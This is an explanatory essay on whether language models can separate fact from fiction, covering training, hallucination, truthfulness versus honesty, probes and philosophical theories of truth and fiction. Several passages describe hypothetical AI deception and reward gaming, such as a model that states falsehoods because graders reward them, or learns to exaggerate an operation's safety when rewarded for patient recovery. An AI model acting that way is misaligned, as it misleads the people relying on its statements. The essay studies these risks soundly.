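# Can a language model be taught to tell fact from fiction?

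## What would it mean for a language model to tell fact from fiction?

A language model is a computer program that calculates how a piece of text is likely to continue. Developers make one by running a learning procedure over an enormous body of writing, and then shape the result into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Some of the people who produced that writing were reporting what they had seen, while others were telling stories, joking, repeating rumours or lying. Can a program that learns from this mixture come to separate true claims from false ones, and both from claims that belong to a story? That is partly a question about training methods and partly a much older one about truth, fiction and testimony.

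### How a model learns

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The procedure splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The procedure then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 0.51. At 0.9, it would be 0.11. The procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make "Paris" a little more probable in that place, and moves on to the next token. For a large model, it repeats this trillions of times.

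Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trace word prediction to Claude Shannon's communication theory of 1948. For decades afterwards, language models predicted words by counting how often one followed another, such as "me" after "Call" and "Ishmael" after "me". A neural network approximates these frequencies instead of storing them, so it can handle sequences that never occurred in its data.

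Finetuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The training algorithm can be the same as in pretraining. A law firm might finetune a model on its contracts, and a researcher might use a few hundred sentences about a made-up disease to see what the model learns.

A model that has only been pretrained simply continues text, and may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin by finetuning it on sample conversations in which a helpful answer follows each question. Then they train it with rewards. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The grader may be a person, a program that checks a sum, or another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second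 model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the weights using the compared pairs, without a second model to predict preferences.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token in its corpus, whoever wrote it, and post-training rewards it for answers the grader approves. Both favour true statements only so far as the corpus's writers or the grader got things right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call this a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues credit several post-training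 methods with reducing hallucinations, but they also argue that learning to predict text would produce some even if the corpus contained no errors.

### What the corpus leaves out

Real corpora contain errors, but they also contain many kinds of writing. Early corpora had named parts, such as Wikipedia, Reddit or a collection of books. Most of the text now comes from automatic web crawls, which deliver trillions of tokens in no particular order. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) had to create their own labels to find out what kinds of writing such a crawl contains. They had a large model sort sample pages into 24 formats, then trained a small classifier to imitate its choices and applied it to 200 billion tokens. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the tokens, news articles 9.0%, encyclopaedia-style articles 3.6% and creative writing 1.9%.

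These labels describe a page's style, purpose and origin, not its accuracy. None of the 24 formats is satire, so a satirical news report would presumably be labelled a news article. Wettig and colleagues warn that an organisation's unverified page about itself can look like an encyclopaedia article.

The low figure for creative writing also covers only the web, and fiction makes up a larger share of the books used in training. The first GPT model, in 2018, was trained on about seven thousand novels, and Google's BERT on the same novels and Wikipedia. Roland and So cite a count by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA were fiction. Many engineers believe that novels cover human situations more richly than other text does. Roland and So point out that hardly anyone had examined this belief, but it helps to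 explain why developers have kept novels in the training data.

A text often contains hints of its own kind, such as the heading "Chapter One" or the presence of a dragon, and a model can use these for prediction as it uses any other words. But standard pretraining doesn't supply a dependable label of what kind of text each document is. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, illustrate the gap with two texts about Apple's Tim Cook, a joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore" and a biography that describes him as the company's chief executive. Standard pretraining treats the two as equivalent samples. Crawled pages usually come with a web address, but standard pretraining leaves it out. Even if it were included, the address would identify only the source, not a wrong date in an otherwise careful article.

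### Three abilities behind one phrase

"Telling fact from fiction" can mean recognising that a text is fiction, judging whether a claim is true, or asserting only what is true. People tend to treat these as the same thing because educated adults mostly do all three, but a language model can do some and not others.

Today's models are good at recognising well-known fiction. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked a model whether an entity is real or fictional and measured the probability of "real" as the continuation. They subtracted the average for 24 fictional entities from the average for 24 real ones, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. For famous inventions such as Hogwarts, the separation remained high in the small open model Qwen3-8B even after they had finetuned it on documents that treated thousands of false claims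 as true. However, this only tests names, and these are easy ones because many web pages describe Hogwarts as fictional.

Being able to recognize fiction does not protect a model against falsehoods that nobody presents as fiction. GPT-3, a model from 2020, would repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A model could do this even if it correctly identified every wizard as fictional. A model could also judge statements accurately but fail to recognize fiction. If a short story opens with six accurate sentences about the streets of London, a model may judge each of them correctly without noticing that they belong to a story.

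A model can also learn to judge whether an answer is right without being able to produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found this in *The Future of Facts* using made-up facts, such as that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. They finetuned models from four open families, at two sizes each, on ten paraphrases of each fact. At intervals, they asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to judge whether a proposed cure was right. For part of the training, the models could confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one well above chance, but almost never produced the answer unaided. How well a model judges depends on what it has to reject, though. If the question is about France's capital, for example, "Banana" is a much easier answer to rule out than "London".

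A further experiment produced the opposite split. Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences so that each question had a new answer. The models switched to the new answer and almost never gave the old one. But when asked to check the old and new answers, they approved both, so the correction was less complete than their own answers suggested.

A program that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it is useless, so the aim has to include answering a fair share of questions. The aim also has to allow a model to write things that are untrue, because a large part of what people ask for is fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of real conversations between people and chatbots, classified 195,271 of 573,453 English-language conversations (about 34%) as fiction. Its definition was deliberately broad and included anything without a basis in real-world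 facts, so a stricter one would give a lower share. A model that writes a murder mystery on request is not claiming that a murder took place. To assert only truths, then, a model needs some ability to tell when it is making an assertion.

### Words for untruth

The sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1942" is false, because the bridge opened in 1932. A minimal notion of truth is enough for most purposes here. On this notion, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and a statement is false if things are not as it states. Philosophers have richer theories of truth, but most of them accept this much.

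A tour guide who misremembers when the bridge opened and says 1942 is mistaken, because he believes the false claim. A guide who knows better and says 1942 to win a bet is lying, which usually means deliberately stating a falsehood one does not believe. A novelist who has her characters attend the opening in wartime is writing a fictional statement, which she offers for readers to imagine without making a claim about the real bridge. If researchers write two hundred fake news articles with the date 1942 and finetune a model on them as if they were genuine, the date is an invented fact, meaning a falsehood designed to look like a report.

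The sentence is the same in all four cases, but the speakers differ in what they believe and in what they are doing with the words. A string of tokens shows neither directly. Fictional statements can also be true, as when the novelist gets the date right, which is one reason philosophers do not define fiction as falsehood.

Researchers who test models also have a practical reason to separate fictional statements from newly invented ones. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses one set of synthetic statements that no model can have seen in training and another set drawn from existing fiction, such as the location of Quahog, the cartoon town in Rhode Island. Because a model may well recognise Quahog but has no such familiarity with a synthetic claim, a good result on the fictional set tells us little about how the model would treat a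 new fabrication.

### Truthful and honest

Mistakes and lies both yield false statements, and the difference lies in the speaker's beliefs. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, carried this difference over to machines with three definitions, each of which covers every statement S:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- It is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
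- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Honesty alone is not enough, because a model whose training text ends before an election may name the former president, an answer that is wrong but consistent with everything the model holds internally. A model could also be truthful without being honest if it held the mirror superstition internally but denied it in its answers because graders reward the denial. Evans and colleagues, however, expect a fully truthful system to be honest almost always.

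They recommend truthfulness as the standard to enforce, mainly because people can check statements against the world without settling what a program believes, or whether it believes anything. They also see a perverse incentive in rewarding honesty, since a system rewarded for false statements and penalized for dishonesty can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehoods. And in a large system, the part that speaks may believe what it says while other parts contain the correct information, like a company spokesperson whose colleagues haven't told her the truth.

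This choice requires somebody to know what is true. Evans and colleagues accept that nobody always does, so they soften the standard. A system should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of its time could feasibly have recognised as such. For the same reason, they drop the usual definition of a lie, which refers to belief and intention. They define an AI "lie" as a false statement that some process has strongly selected because it benefits the speaker, with little or no selection for truth. DeepSeek's birthdays would hardly count as lies under this definition, since no one gains from a wrong date.

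### Activations, probes and calibration

Checking whether a model is honest requires a way to find out what it holds internally, apart from what it writes. As a model processes text, each layer turns the tokens into long lists of numbers called activations. These change with every input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property of the input or of the model's state. To build one for truth, they run the model on many statements they already know to be true or false, record the activations, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The simplest formula multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds the results. Probes can detect other properties too. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* uses probes on a small model's activations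 to predict whether, when the small model is uncertain about the next token, a larger model would also be uncertain.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about whether a statement is true, but not whether the model uses that information. Still, probing results have changed the discussion. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, judged the statistical methods behind these models poorly suited to separating correct from incorrect information. Since then, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues report in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, probing studies have found simple geometric patterns in the activations that separate true statements from false ones.

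A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. A calibrated model may still be unable to tell fact from fiction. If half the statements on a list are true, a model that gives each one a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell which ones are true.

### The question

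A reader commenting on *Negation Neglect*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a novel in which the singer Ed Sheeran wins an Olympic medal. The novel is popular enough for models to memorise its contents, and nobody ever writes that he didn't win one in real life. Would a model trained on this corpus report the medal as a fact?

A model that could fully tell fact from fiction would recognise the medal as part of a novel. It would judge the plain claim that Sheeran won one to be false, or at least very doubtful, and would not assert it when a user asks about his life, though it could still discuss the plot. It would have to do the same for books it has never encountered and when questions are designed to mislead it. It is an open question whether any kind of training can produce such a model and, if so, whether the distinction has to come from the text itself, information about where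 the text came from, or a grader who already knows the answer.

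## Which account of truth could training follow?

A grader who rewards a model for true answers has to decide which answers are true, and for most questions that takes no philosophy. The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, so anyone with a reference book can mark "1942" wrong. Philosophers agree on the date but disagree about what makes it the true answer, and their accounts suggest different things for a training procedure to reward. The classic authors weren't writing about training, so the reward attached to each account is an inference from what they wrote.

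The minimal notion of truth, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, follows the schema "X is true if and only if p", which the Polish logician Alfred Tarski used in the 1930s. A sentence replaces p, and a name for that sentence replaces X. In the example, the left side is about a sentence and the right side is about snow. Tarski required a definition of truth for a language to yield every instance of the schema for that language, and he showed how to build one for certain formal languages. He thought everyday language was unsuitable for such a definition because it contains sentences like "This sentence is false", which the schema makes true if it is false and false if it is true.

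The schema can't be used to find out whether snow is white. It also doesn't settle which side explains the other, since "if and only if" means only that both sides are true or both are false. The philosopher Colin McGinn used the schema to argue against the view that a belief is true when it coheres with other beliefs. If the belief that snow falls from the sky is true exactly when it coheres, then by the schema snow falls exactly when the belief coheres, and the weather seems to depend on opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* replies that this conclusion requires reading "if and only if" as "because". That answers the objection about dependence, but it doesn't explain why snowfall and opinion would always match.

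### Matching the world

On a correspondence account, a belief is true because of how things are outside it. Russell (1912) gives the example of Charles I in *The Problems of Philosophy*. The belief that he died on the scaffold is true because of an event in 1649. The belief that he died in bed would be false however vividly someone held it.

Russell wanted his account of truth to allow for false beliefs, such as Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio. If believing were a relation between Othello and a single object, Desdemona's love for Cassio, he could not have the belief, because there is no such love. Russell therefore treats the belief as a relation among four things: Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio. It is true if loving connects Desdemona to Cassio, in that direction, and false otherwise. Russell later gave up this analysis, but the correspondence theory does not depend on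 it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) explains that the narrow theory defines truth as correspondence to a fact, while the term "correspondence theory" usually covers any view on which truth consists in a relation to reality.

A grader based on the correspondence account of truth would reward answers that match checks on the world. It could run a model's code, weigh a sample or compare a forecast with the next day's temperature. But it can reward only agreement with the check, so a thermometer that reads two degrees too high would train the model to predict temperatures that are two degrees too high.

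The usual objection to the correspondence theory is that we could never know anything is true, because nobody can step outside their own beliefs and compare them with reality. The reply is that a belief may correspond to the facts even if nobody can confirm it by direct comparison, and that indirect evidence may be good enough. *Truth, correspondence theory of* (Rasmussen, 2018) raises the separate problem of what the truth that there are no hobbits could correspond to. Some philosophers answer by accepting negative facts, such as the fact that the world contains no hobbits. A grader has a more practical version of the problem. It can't observe an absence directly, so it has to judge whether people would have found hobbits by now if they existed.

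### Fitting in with other beliefs

Defenders of a coherence account hold that a claim's truth depends on how it relates to other claims. Consistency alone is too weak a relation, because two claims can each be consistent with a body of beliefs and still contradict each other. Defenders therefore require a stronger relation, such as the other claims entailing the new one, or the new claim and the others helping to explain each other. They also have to say whose beliefs count. Some choose the largest consistent set of beliefs that people hold now, others choose what people like us would believe at the limit of inquiry, and others choose the beliefs of an all-knowing being.

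Pretraining rewards fit with the statistical patterns of the corpus, which is different from the coherence that coherence theorists have in mind. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) uses "coherence" for that statistical fit when it argues that transformers, the kind of neural network behind these models, are optimised for coherence and that their objective does not permit them to track truth. A model can fit the corpus by saying that the Earth is round when it continues an astronomy textbook and flat when it continues a flat-Earth forum, but no coherence theorist would call those two claims together a coherent body of beliefs. The claim about truth is also too strong, because a model lowers its penalty by predicting the bridge's true opening year when an accurate encyclopaedia gives it.

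A real coherence reward would go to answers that fit with other accepted statements. It could miss errors that leave those statements consistent with one another, such as adding ten years to every date in a history of the world. Work on the bridge would then run from 1933 to 1942 instead of from 1923 to 1932, but the order of events and the intervals between them would stay the same. If the weekdays and leap years were adjusted too, a grader that only compared the statements with one another would give both histories the same marks. To prefer the real one, it would need at least one date that there is reason to trust.

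### Bishop Stubbs and the good novel

Bertrand Russell made the classic case against the coherence theory of truth in *Philosophical Essays* (1910). He was answering the philosopher Harold Joachim, who held that only the whole system of truths is fully true, that any single judgement is only partly true, and that error consists in taking such a judgement for the unqualified truth. Russell pointed out that, on this view, someone is in error if they say with complete confidence that William Stubbs, a historian and bishop of Oxford, wore a bishop's gaiters. But a philosopher could say that Stubbs was hanged for murder, while remembering that every such statement is only partly true, and not be in error, and a jury that reasoned the same way would be right whether it convicted or acquitted.

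A follower of Joachim would reply that nobody who understands the theory would say this about Stubbs, because the hanging clashes with known facts. Russell answers that those facts must be true in the ordinary sense before they can rule anything out, and that is the sense the theory was supposed to explain. If only coherence matters, one can put together a set of false propositions that the hanging fits into. Russell compares such a set to "a good novel" and sees no evidence that it must be less coherent than the truth.

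Joachim identified the true system with a single, ideally complete experience. Russell replied that a reader can picture Stubbs on the gallows without believing he was hanged, just as people picture events in novels without believing them. Picturing the scene is also an experience, so experience can select the true system from its rivals only if it means becoming aware of particular truths, which brings back the ordinary notion of truth.

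The idealists held that reality is something like a system of thought. According to Russell's *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), they replied that any set of propositions short of the whole truth is internally inconsistent, so a false novel would contradict itself if someone worked out enough of its consequences. This would be true if everything about Stubbs were connected to everything else in the universe, because then no one could change one fact without affecting all the others. Russell had attacked that premise in 1910, calling it the axiom of internal relations, and complained that Joachim assumed it without argument. A novelist who invents a hanging doesn't seem to contradict unrelated facts, such as those about snow.

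Modern coherence theorists have a better answer. They hold that truth is coherence with a set of propositions that people believe, and nobody believes the set in which Stubbs was hanged. The philosopher Ralph Walker objected that this leaves unexplained what makes it true that people believe one set and not the other. If a fact about people makes it true, at least one truth seems to rest on a fact. If coherence makes it true, the novel can include a chapter in which everyone believes Stubbs was hanged. According to the encyclopedia, coherence theorists can accept the fact that people hold certain beliefs, while insisting that the statement reporting it is true because it coheres.

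Philosophers still disagree about how much Russell's argument achieved. *The coherence theory of truth*, a short text apparently from Frank Ramsey's manuscripts of the late 1920s, calls the argument conclusive. In *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, Candlish and Damnjanovic suspect that none of the philosophers usually called coherence theorists held the view as people now describe it. They argue that Russell invented the theory he refuted.

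The modern reply depends on belief, which matters more for training. People can set the novel aside because they know they don't believe it. A corpus mixes the novel with the biography, mostly without labels. To apply the modern coherence account, a developer would first have to separate what writers asserted from what they made up, which is a large part of what the model was supposed to learn. This is an inference from the philosophical debate, and it counts against coherence as the only source of a training signal, whatever its merits as a definition of truth.

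### Coherence as evidence

Coherence can still be evidence of truth. Russell distinguished the nature of truth from a criterion of truth, a sign by which people recognise it, and compared a criterion to a trade mark. The label on a bottle is evidence that a certain firm made the contents, but being made by that firm is not the same as having its label. If it were, a forged label would make the contents genuine. Russell doubted that truth has a universal criterion, but he called coherence an important test once people already know a fair number of truths.

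In *The Nature of Thought* (1939), the American philosopher Brand Blanshard argued that truth consists in coherence because coherence is the test of truth. He rejected the view that truth is correspondence to reality, because a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might then still fail to match reality, and coherence would not be a test of truth. Nicholas Rescher answered that this argument works only if coherence is an infallible test. If it is a good test that sometimes fails, we should expect coherent beliefs to be false occasionally.

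Graders can use consistency as a fallible test of truth. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, anyone could tell that at least two were wrong without knowing the real one. A consistency check would have found nothing if the model had given the same wrong date three times. Attempts to find truth inside a model by looking for consistent internal states have a similar limit. *Are language models rational?* (2024) addresses the separate question of whether a model is obliged to be consistent. It argues that models finetuned for truthfulness can be, whereas pretraining alone teaches a model to match a corpus that contradicts itself.

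### What works, and what would survive inquiry

Pragmatists connect truth with what people do to find it and what they can do once they have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) traces this view mainly to Charles Sanders Peirce, who proposed that true beliefs are those that people will accept at the end of inquiry, and William James, who defined truth in terms of usefulness.

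In *Pragmatic Theory of Truth*, a selection from his *Pragmatism* of 1907, James accepts that true ideas agree with reality, so his account doesn't permit us to believe whatever is useful. He asks what this agreement amounts to in practice, and answers that we can verify true ideas. In one of his examples, a man lost in the woods finds what looks like a cow path and thinks there must be a house at the end of it. If he follows the path and reaches the house, he has verified his idea.

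A reward modeled on James's account would go to predictions that succeed, such as a correct forecast of rain or directions that get a driver to the station. In these cases it would be hard to distinguish from a correspondence reward. The two differ when a false belief is useful. An anxious patient might recover better if they believe an operation is safer than it is, so a model rewarded for patients' recovery could learn to exaggerate its safety. James would reply that a true belief has to keep working alongside the rest of our experience, so a comforting error will eventually cause trouble. That is often right, but some errors, such as a wrong date for an obscure king, may never cause any.

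Peirce's version sets a higher standard, since a true statement must be one that would survive further investigation. A grader can't know where inquiry would end, but can approximate a little more of the process. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes a proposal in which an evaluator cross-examines a model about a doubtful statement. One question is whether the evaluator would significantly change their mind after a day of independent research on the topic. A reward based on the answer would still depend on the model answering honestly, but it would aim at the evaluator's considered opinion instead of their first impression.

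Peirce's account has difficulty with facts whose evidence has been lost. Either Jane Austen wrote exactly ten sentences on 17 November 1807 or she did not, and presumably no investigation will ever settle it. Peirce thought it unphilosophical to assume that a meaningful question would stay unanswered if people investigated for long enough. That is a sensible attitude for a scientist, but investigation cannot recover evidence that no longer exists. In training, the case is easy to handle, because a grader following any of these accounts can reward the model for saying that nobody knows.

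A related view makes truth depend on agreement within a community. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) recommends such a consensus theory for language models. It argues that because their training data is arbitrary, their internal representations need not picture a world independent of language. It also warns that "truth in LLMs" would become meaningless on a correspondence theory. But the training data explains why a model gives a certain date for the bridge, not what would make that date correct. If everyone came to believe that the bridge opened in 1942, the date it actually opened would not change. A consensus reward would be easy to build, since a majority vote can supply it, but it would pass on any errors the majority shared.

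### Nothing more than each claim

Deflationists think it is a mistake to search for the nature of truth. Ramsey argued in 1927 that "it is true that Caesar was murdered" means no more than that Caesar was murdered. Horwich (1998), in *Truth*, credits the rough idea to Ramsey, Frege, Wittgenstein, Ayer, Strawson and Quine, and calls his own version minimalism. Minimalism holds that a theory of truth needs only the instances of a schema like Tarski's, applied to propositions, and that truth has no underlying nature of the kind chemists found when they discovered that water is H2O. The word "true" is useful because it lets people endorse claims they cannot list, as in "everything the witness said was true".

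Applied to training, minimalism would give a separate rule for each claim, such as rewarding "the bridge opened in 1932" if the bridge opened in 1932, and "snow is white" if snow is white. "Reward true answers" would be shorthand for an endless list of these rules. Finetuning on questions with checked answers comes close to this and has the same weakness, since no list includes the questions nobody has thought of yet. How a model extends the list depends on what it has learned about bridges and snow, and minimalism doesn't help with that.

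Critics object that truth seems to explain things, since people with true beliefs about train times tend to catch their trains. This suggests that truth is a real property with real effects. Horwich can reply that the facts of each case are enough to explain it. For example, a passenger caught her train because she believed that it left at nine, she arrived before nine, and it left at nine. The general statement about true beliefs summarizes many such explanations.

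If that is right, a model can answer well without having found an underlying property that all true claims share. It could still have a single internal marker for the claims it treats as true, just as a person has the same attitude, belief, toward a fact about snow and a fact about trains, even if the two facts have nothing else in common.

### Different truths for different subjects

Pluralists hold that truth can consist in different things in different areas. Crispin Wright's *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) is the best-known starting point for this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* describes correspondence as one ingredient of pluralism. W. V. Quine had earlier distinguished science from ethics in a similar way. He argued that scientists can test their claims against the course of nature, but people can test a moral claim only against their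 other moral standards, so coherence is the best ethics can have.

A pluralist developer would use different graders for different subjects, perhaps a proof checker for mathematics, measurements for physics, and fit with considered moral judgements for ethics. Developers already use several kinds of grader, but this isn't evidence that they are pluralists, because different subjects can need different tests even if truth is the same in all of them. A doctor who uses a thermometer for fever and an X-ray for fractures doesn't suppose that "she has a fever" and "she has a fracture" are true in different senses.

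Pluralism also has trouble with arguments that combine moral and factual claims. For example, if torturing prisoners is wrong and a guard tortured a prisoner, then the guard did wrong. A valid argument is supposed to preserve truth, but if the moral premise is true by coherence and the factual one by correspondence, it is unclear which property the argument preserves. Pluralists usually answer that both properties play a single general role, and that the argument preserves whatever plays that role. A training procedure would need a similar way to treat both kinds of truth as one, because ordinary answers mix facts and values in the same sentence and the model receives one score.

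### Does machine learning assume correspondence?

Jones and Bergen write that AI research "often implicitly operates on a correspondence theory of truth". The field's vocabulary supports this claim, since researchers call the answers they train and test against "ground truth". Remote sensing researchers have used that term since the 1960s for measurements made on the ground, as opposed to interpretations of images taken from far away.

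However, the procedure rewards matching a label. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, show how far labels can be from measurements. A popular dataset for classifying mushrooms as edible or poisonous takes its labels from a field guide. The dataset's makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and kept no record of which ones they were. A classifier that labels one of these mushrooms poisonous is scored as correct for matching a cautious decision, and may have learned nothing about the mushroom. In another case, undocumented processing had made a public MRI dataset artificially easy, and a model's performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans.

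Sometimes the label records only agreement among annotators. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski examined data in which annotators had labelled emotions and a consensus served as the correct answer. A language model trained on the consensus predicted it better than 87% of the annotators did, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model had learned what the annotators tend to settle on as a group, and it would be odd to conclude that it understood emotions better than most of them.

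Högberg and colleagues conclude that ground truths are constructed and that researchers should stop treating them as neutral, pre-existing values. This is convincing for datasets. One team's model classified Martian terrain with 74% accuracy using 14 categories and 92% using 5 broader ones, and which set is better depends on what a mission needs. But choosing the categories settles which question to ask, and the answer for a particular patch of ground isn't chosen in the same way. Another of their examples relies on this difference. A catalogue of Martian craters counted an impact as fresh only if there were images from before and after it. Their point that some fresh craters were probably mislabelled makes sense only if a crater's age doesn't depend on the catalogue.

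So the training procedure doesn't depend on any one account of truth, but the people who correct the labels usually assume that a label can be wrong about the thing it describes. That assumption is equally compatible with correspondence, in the broad sense, and with deflationism. A deflationist can say that the label "poisonous" is wrong because the mushroom is edible, without saying anything more about truth. Neither the datasets nor the corrections require facts of the kind Russell described.

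### A theory of truth or a reliable label?

A developer might therefore reasonably ignore the theories and look for a reliable way to label answers. Russell held that people settle whether a particular thing is true by looking into that thing, not by reflecting generally on what "truth" means. The main accounts also agree about nearly everything that a grader could check. Evans and colleagues expected larger models to develop a better implicit grasp of what determines truth in different areas, such as evidence, proof and the origin of a claim. They hoped that good prompts or finetuning on a small dataset might then be enough to make models use it.

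Labels cannot show the model which distinction they are meant to teach. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) points out that researchers need clear, well-settled claims for training and testing, and that on such claims truth coincides with several other properties. A true claim might also be easy to verify online, believed by most Westerners, or accepted by the scientific community. Suppose a developer labels a thousand claims, and scientists accept all the true ones and reject all the false ones. A model that has learned "true" and a model that has learned "accepted by scientists" will both score 100%, and more labels of the same kind would not distinguish them.

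The choice between accounts of truth matters when accepted opinion is wrong. In 1950 most geologists rejected the idea that continents drift. Training labels based on expert opinion at the time could have been consistent and carefully checked, yet false on this point. A developer would look for such errors only if they wanted something other than agreement with the labels. One possible test is to train a model only on texts from before a certain date, then ask it questions that later evidence settled against the consensus of that time. Its answers would still be graded against today's labels, which may also be wrong.

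This suggests that a developer does not need a complete theory of truth, only a concept of truth that allows even the best available labels to be wrong. That conclusion is an inference from these sources, not a position defended in any of them. Correspondence and deflationism both provide such a concept. So does Peirce's account, because later inquiry can overturn present opinion. Defining truth as coherence with what people now believe is less suitable, because it allows for one person's mistake but has difficulty with a mistake that fits everything everyone believes.

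Even with a perfect labelling procedure, a developer would have to decide which sentences to label, because a novelist who writes that Bishop Stubbs was hanged is not making a claim about the real bishop.

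## How does fiction differ from falsehood?

Suppose a developer hires people to mark sentences as true or false, and one of them reaches "Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street". Holmes never existed, so the sentence is not true as history. Some philosophers call it false, and others think it has no truth value because the name refers to nobody. But it is true in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, so a quiz about them should accept that address and reject one in Paris. The stories also include real places in London, such as Baker Street, Paddington Station and St Bartholomew's Hospital, where, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Sherlock Holmes' London*, Holmes first meets Dr Watson.

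The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) explains why few philosophers now accept Nelson Goodman's view that literal falsity separates fiction from true report. If falsity were enough, a physics textbook with mistakes would be fiction. Falsity isn't necessary either, since a novel that happened to get everything right would still be a novel.

### Pretending to assert

Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compares a newspaper report with the opening of a novel. In the report, Eileen Shanahan of the New York Times writes that officials rejected a proposal by President Nixon. She is asserting this, so she commits herself to its being true and to believing it. She must also be able to give evidence for it, and it shouldn't be something her readers all obviously know. In the novel, Iris Murdoch writes that a lieutenant named Andrew Chase-White pottered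 in a Dublin garden one Sunday in April 1916. Murdoch doesn't have to give evidence for this, and she isn't insincere if she believes no such man existed.

Searle concludes that Murdoch pretends to make assertions when she writes a novel, without trying to deceive anyone, much as a charades player pretends to be Nixon. He rejects the view that novelists perform a separate act, storytelling, alongside stating and asking, because the act a speaker performs with a sentence depends on its meaning. We use "John can run the mile" to make a statement and "Can John run the mile?" to ask a question. If novelists used sentences to perform a different act, those sentences would need different meanings, and readers would have to learn the language again. Instead, the words keep their ordinary meanings, and author and reader share conventions that suspend the usual commitments of assertion. Those commitments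 still apply to a liar, who breaks one of them.

In the Holmes stories, Doyle pretends to be Watson making assertions about his friend, so he is neither mistaken nor lying when he gives Holmes an address. Other parts of the stories do commit him to facts about the real world, and Searle identifies these by asking what would count as a mistake. Doyle made a mistake if Holmes and Watson travel from Baker Street to Paddington by a geographically impossible route, but not if there was never a Dr Watson. A novel can even contain plain assertions, and Searle thinks the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, is one.

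Searle also claims that no property of a text can identify it as fiction, because the difference lies in the author's intentions. This matters for a model that receives only text. Some scholars have proposed that one device, presenting a character's thoughts in the third person, appears only in fiction, but Ernest Hemingway used it in his early journalism. Such features make it more likely that a text is fiction but don't prove it. In 1980 the Washington Post published "Jimmy's World", an article that Janet Cooke had largely made up. It won a Pulitzer Prize, which she later returned. On Searle's account, the article was a false report, although she could have published the same words as a short story.

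But pretending to assert something is not enough to make fiction. Someone who says "Lovely weather" sarcastically in the rain also pretends to assert something, and so does a comedian who mimics a politician. Searle's account is also hard to apply to machines, because he points out that nobody can pretend without intending to. If a language model has no intentions, the stories it writes are not fiction by his definition, unless the intentions of the person who requested them count.

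### Inviting readers to imagine

Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) compares reading fiction to children's games of make-believe. Children playing in a wood may agree that tree stumps are bears. A stump behind a bush is then a bear in the game, even if nobody has noticed it. Walton calls the stump a prop, and he thinks a novel is a prop too. On his account, a text is fiction if its function is to direct readers to imagine certain things as part of a game of make-believe. A claim is true in the story if readers should imagine it, as they should imagine that Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street.

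Real objects can also be props. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) uses Baker Street as an example. The Holmes stories are about the actual street, so its properties make things true in the stories that Doyle may never have written down, such as that Holmes lived near Regent's Park and probably suffered from the air pollution. But readers need to consider the street as it was in Holmes's time. According to TheArticle's *Holmes' sweet home*, Baker Street was much shorter in the 1890s and its present northern end had another name, so Holmes would have lived closer to Oxford Street than a modern map suggests.

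On Walton's account, a story doesn't need an author. He imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell "Once upon a time there were three bears". People could read and enjoy the story even though nobody had pretended anything. This makes his account easier than Searle's to apply to text from a machine.

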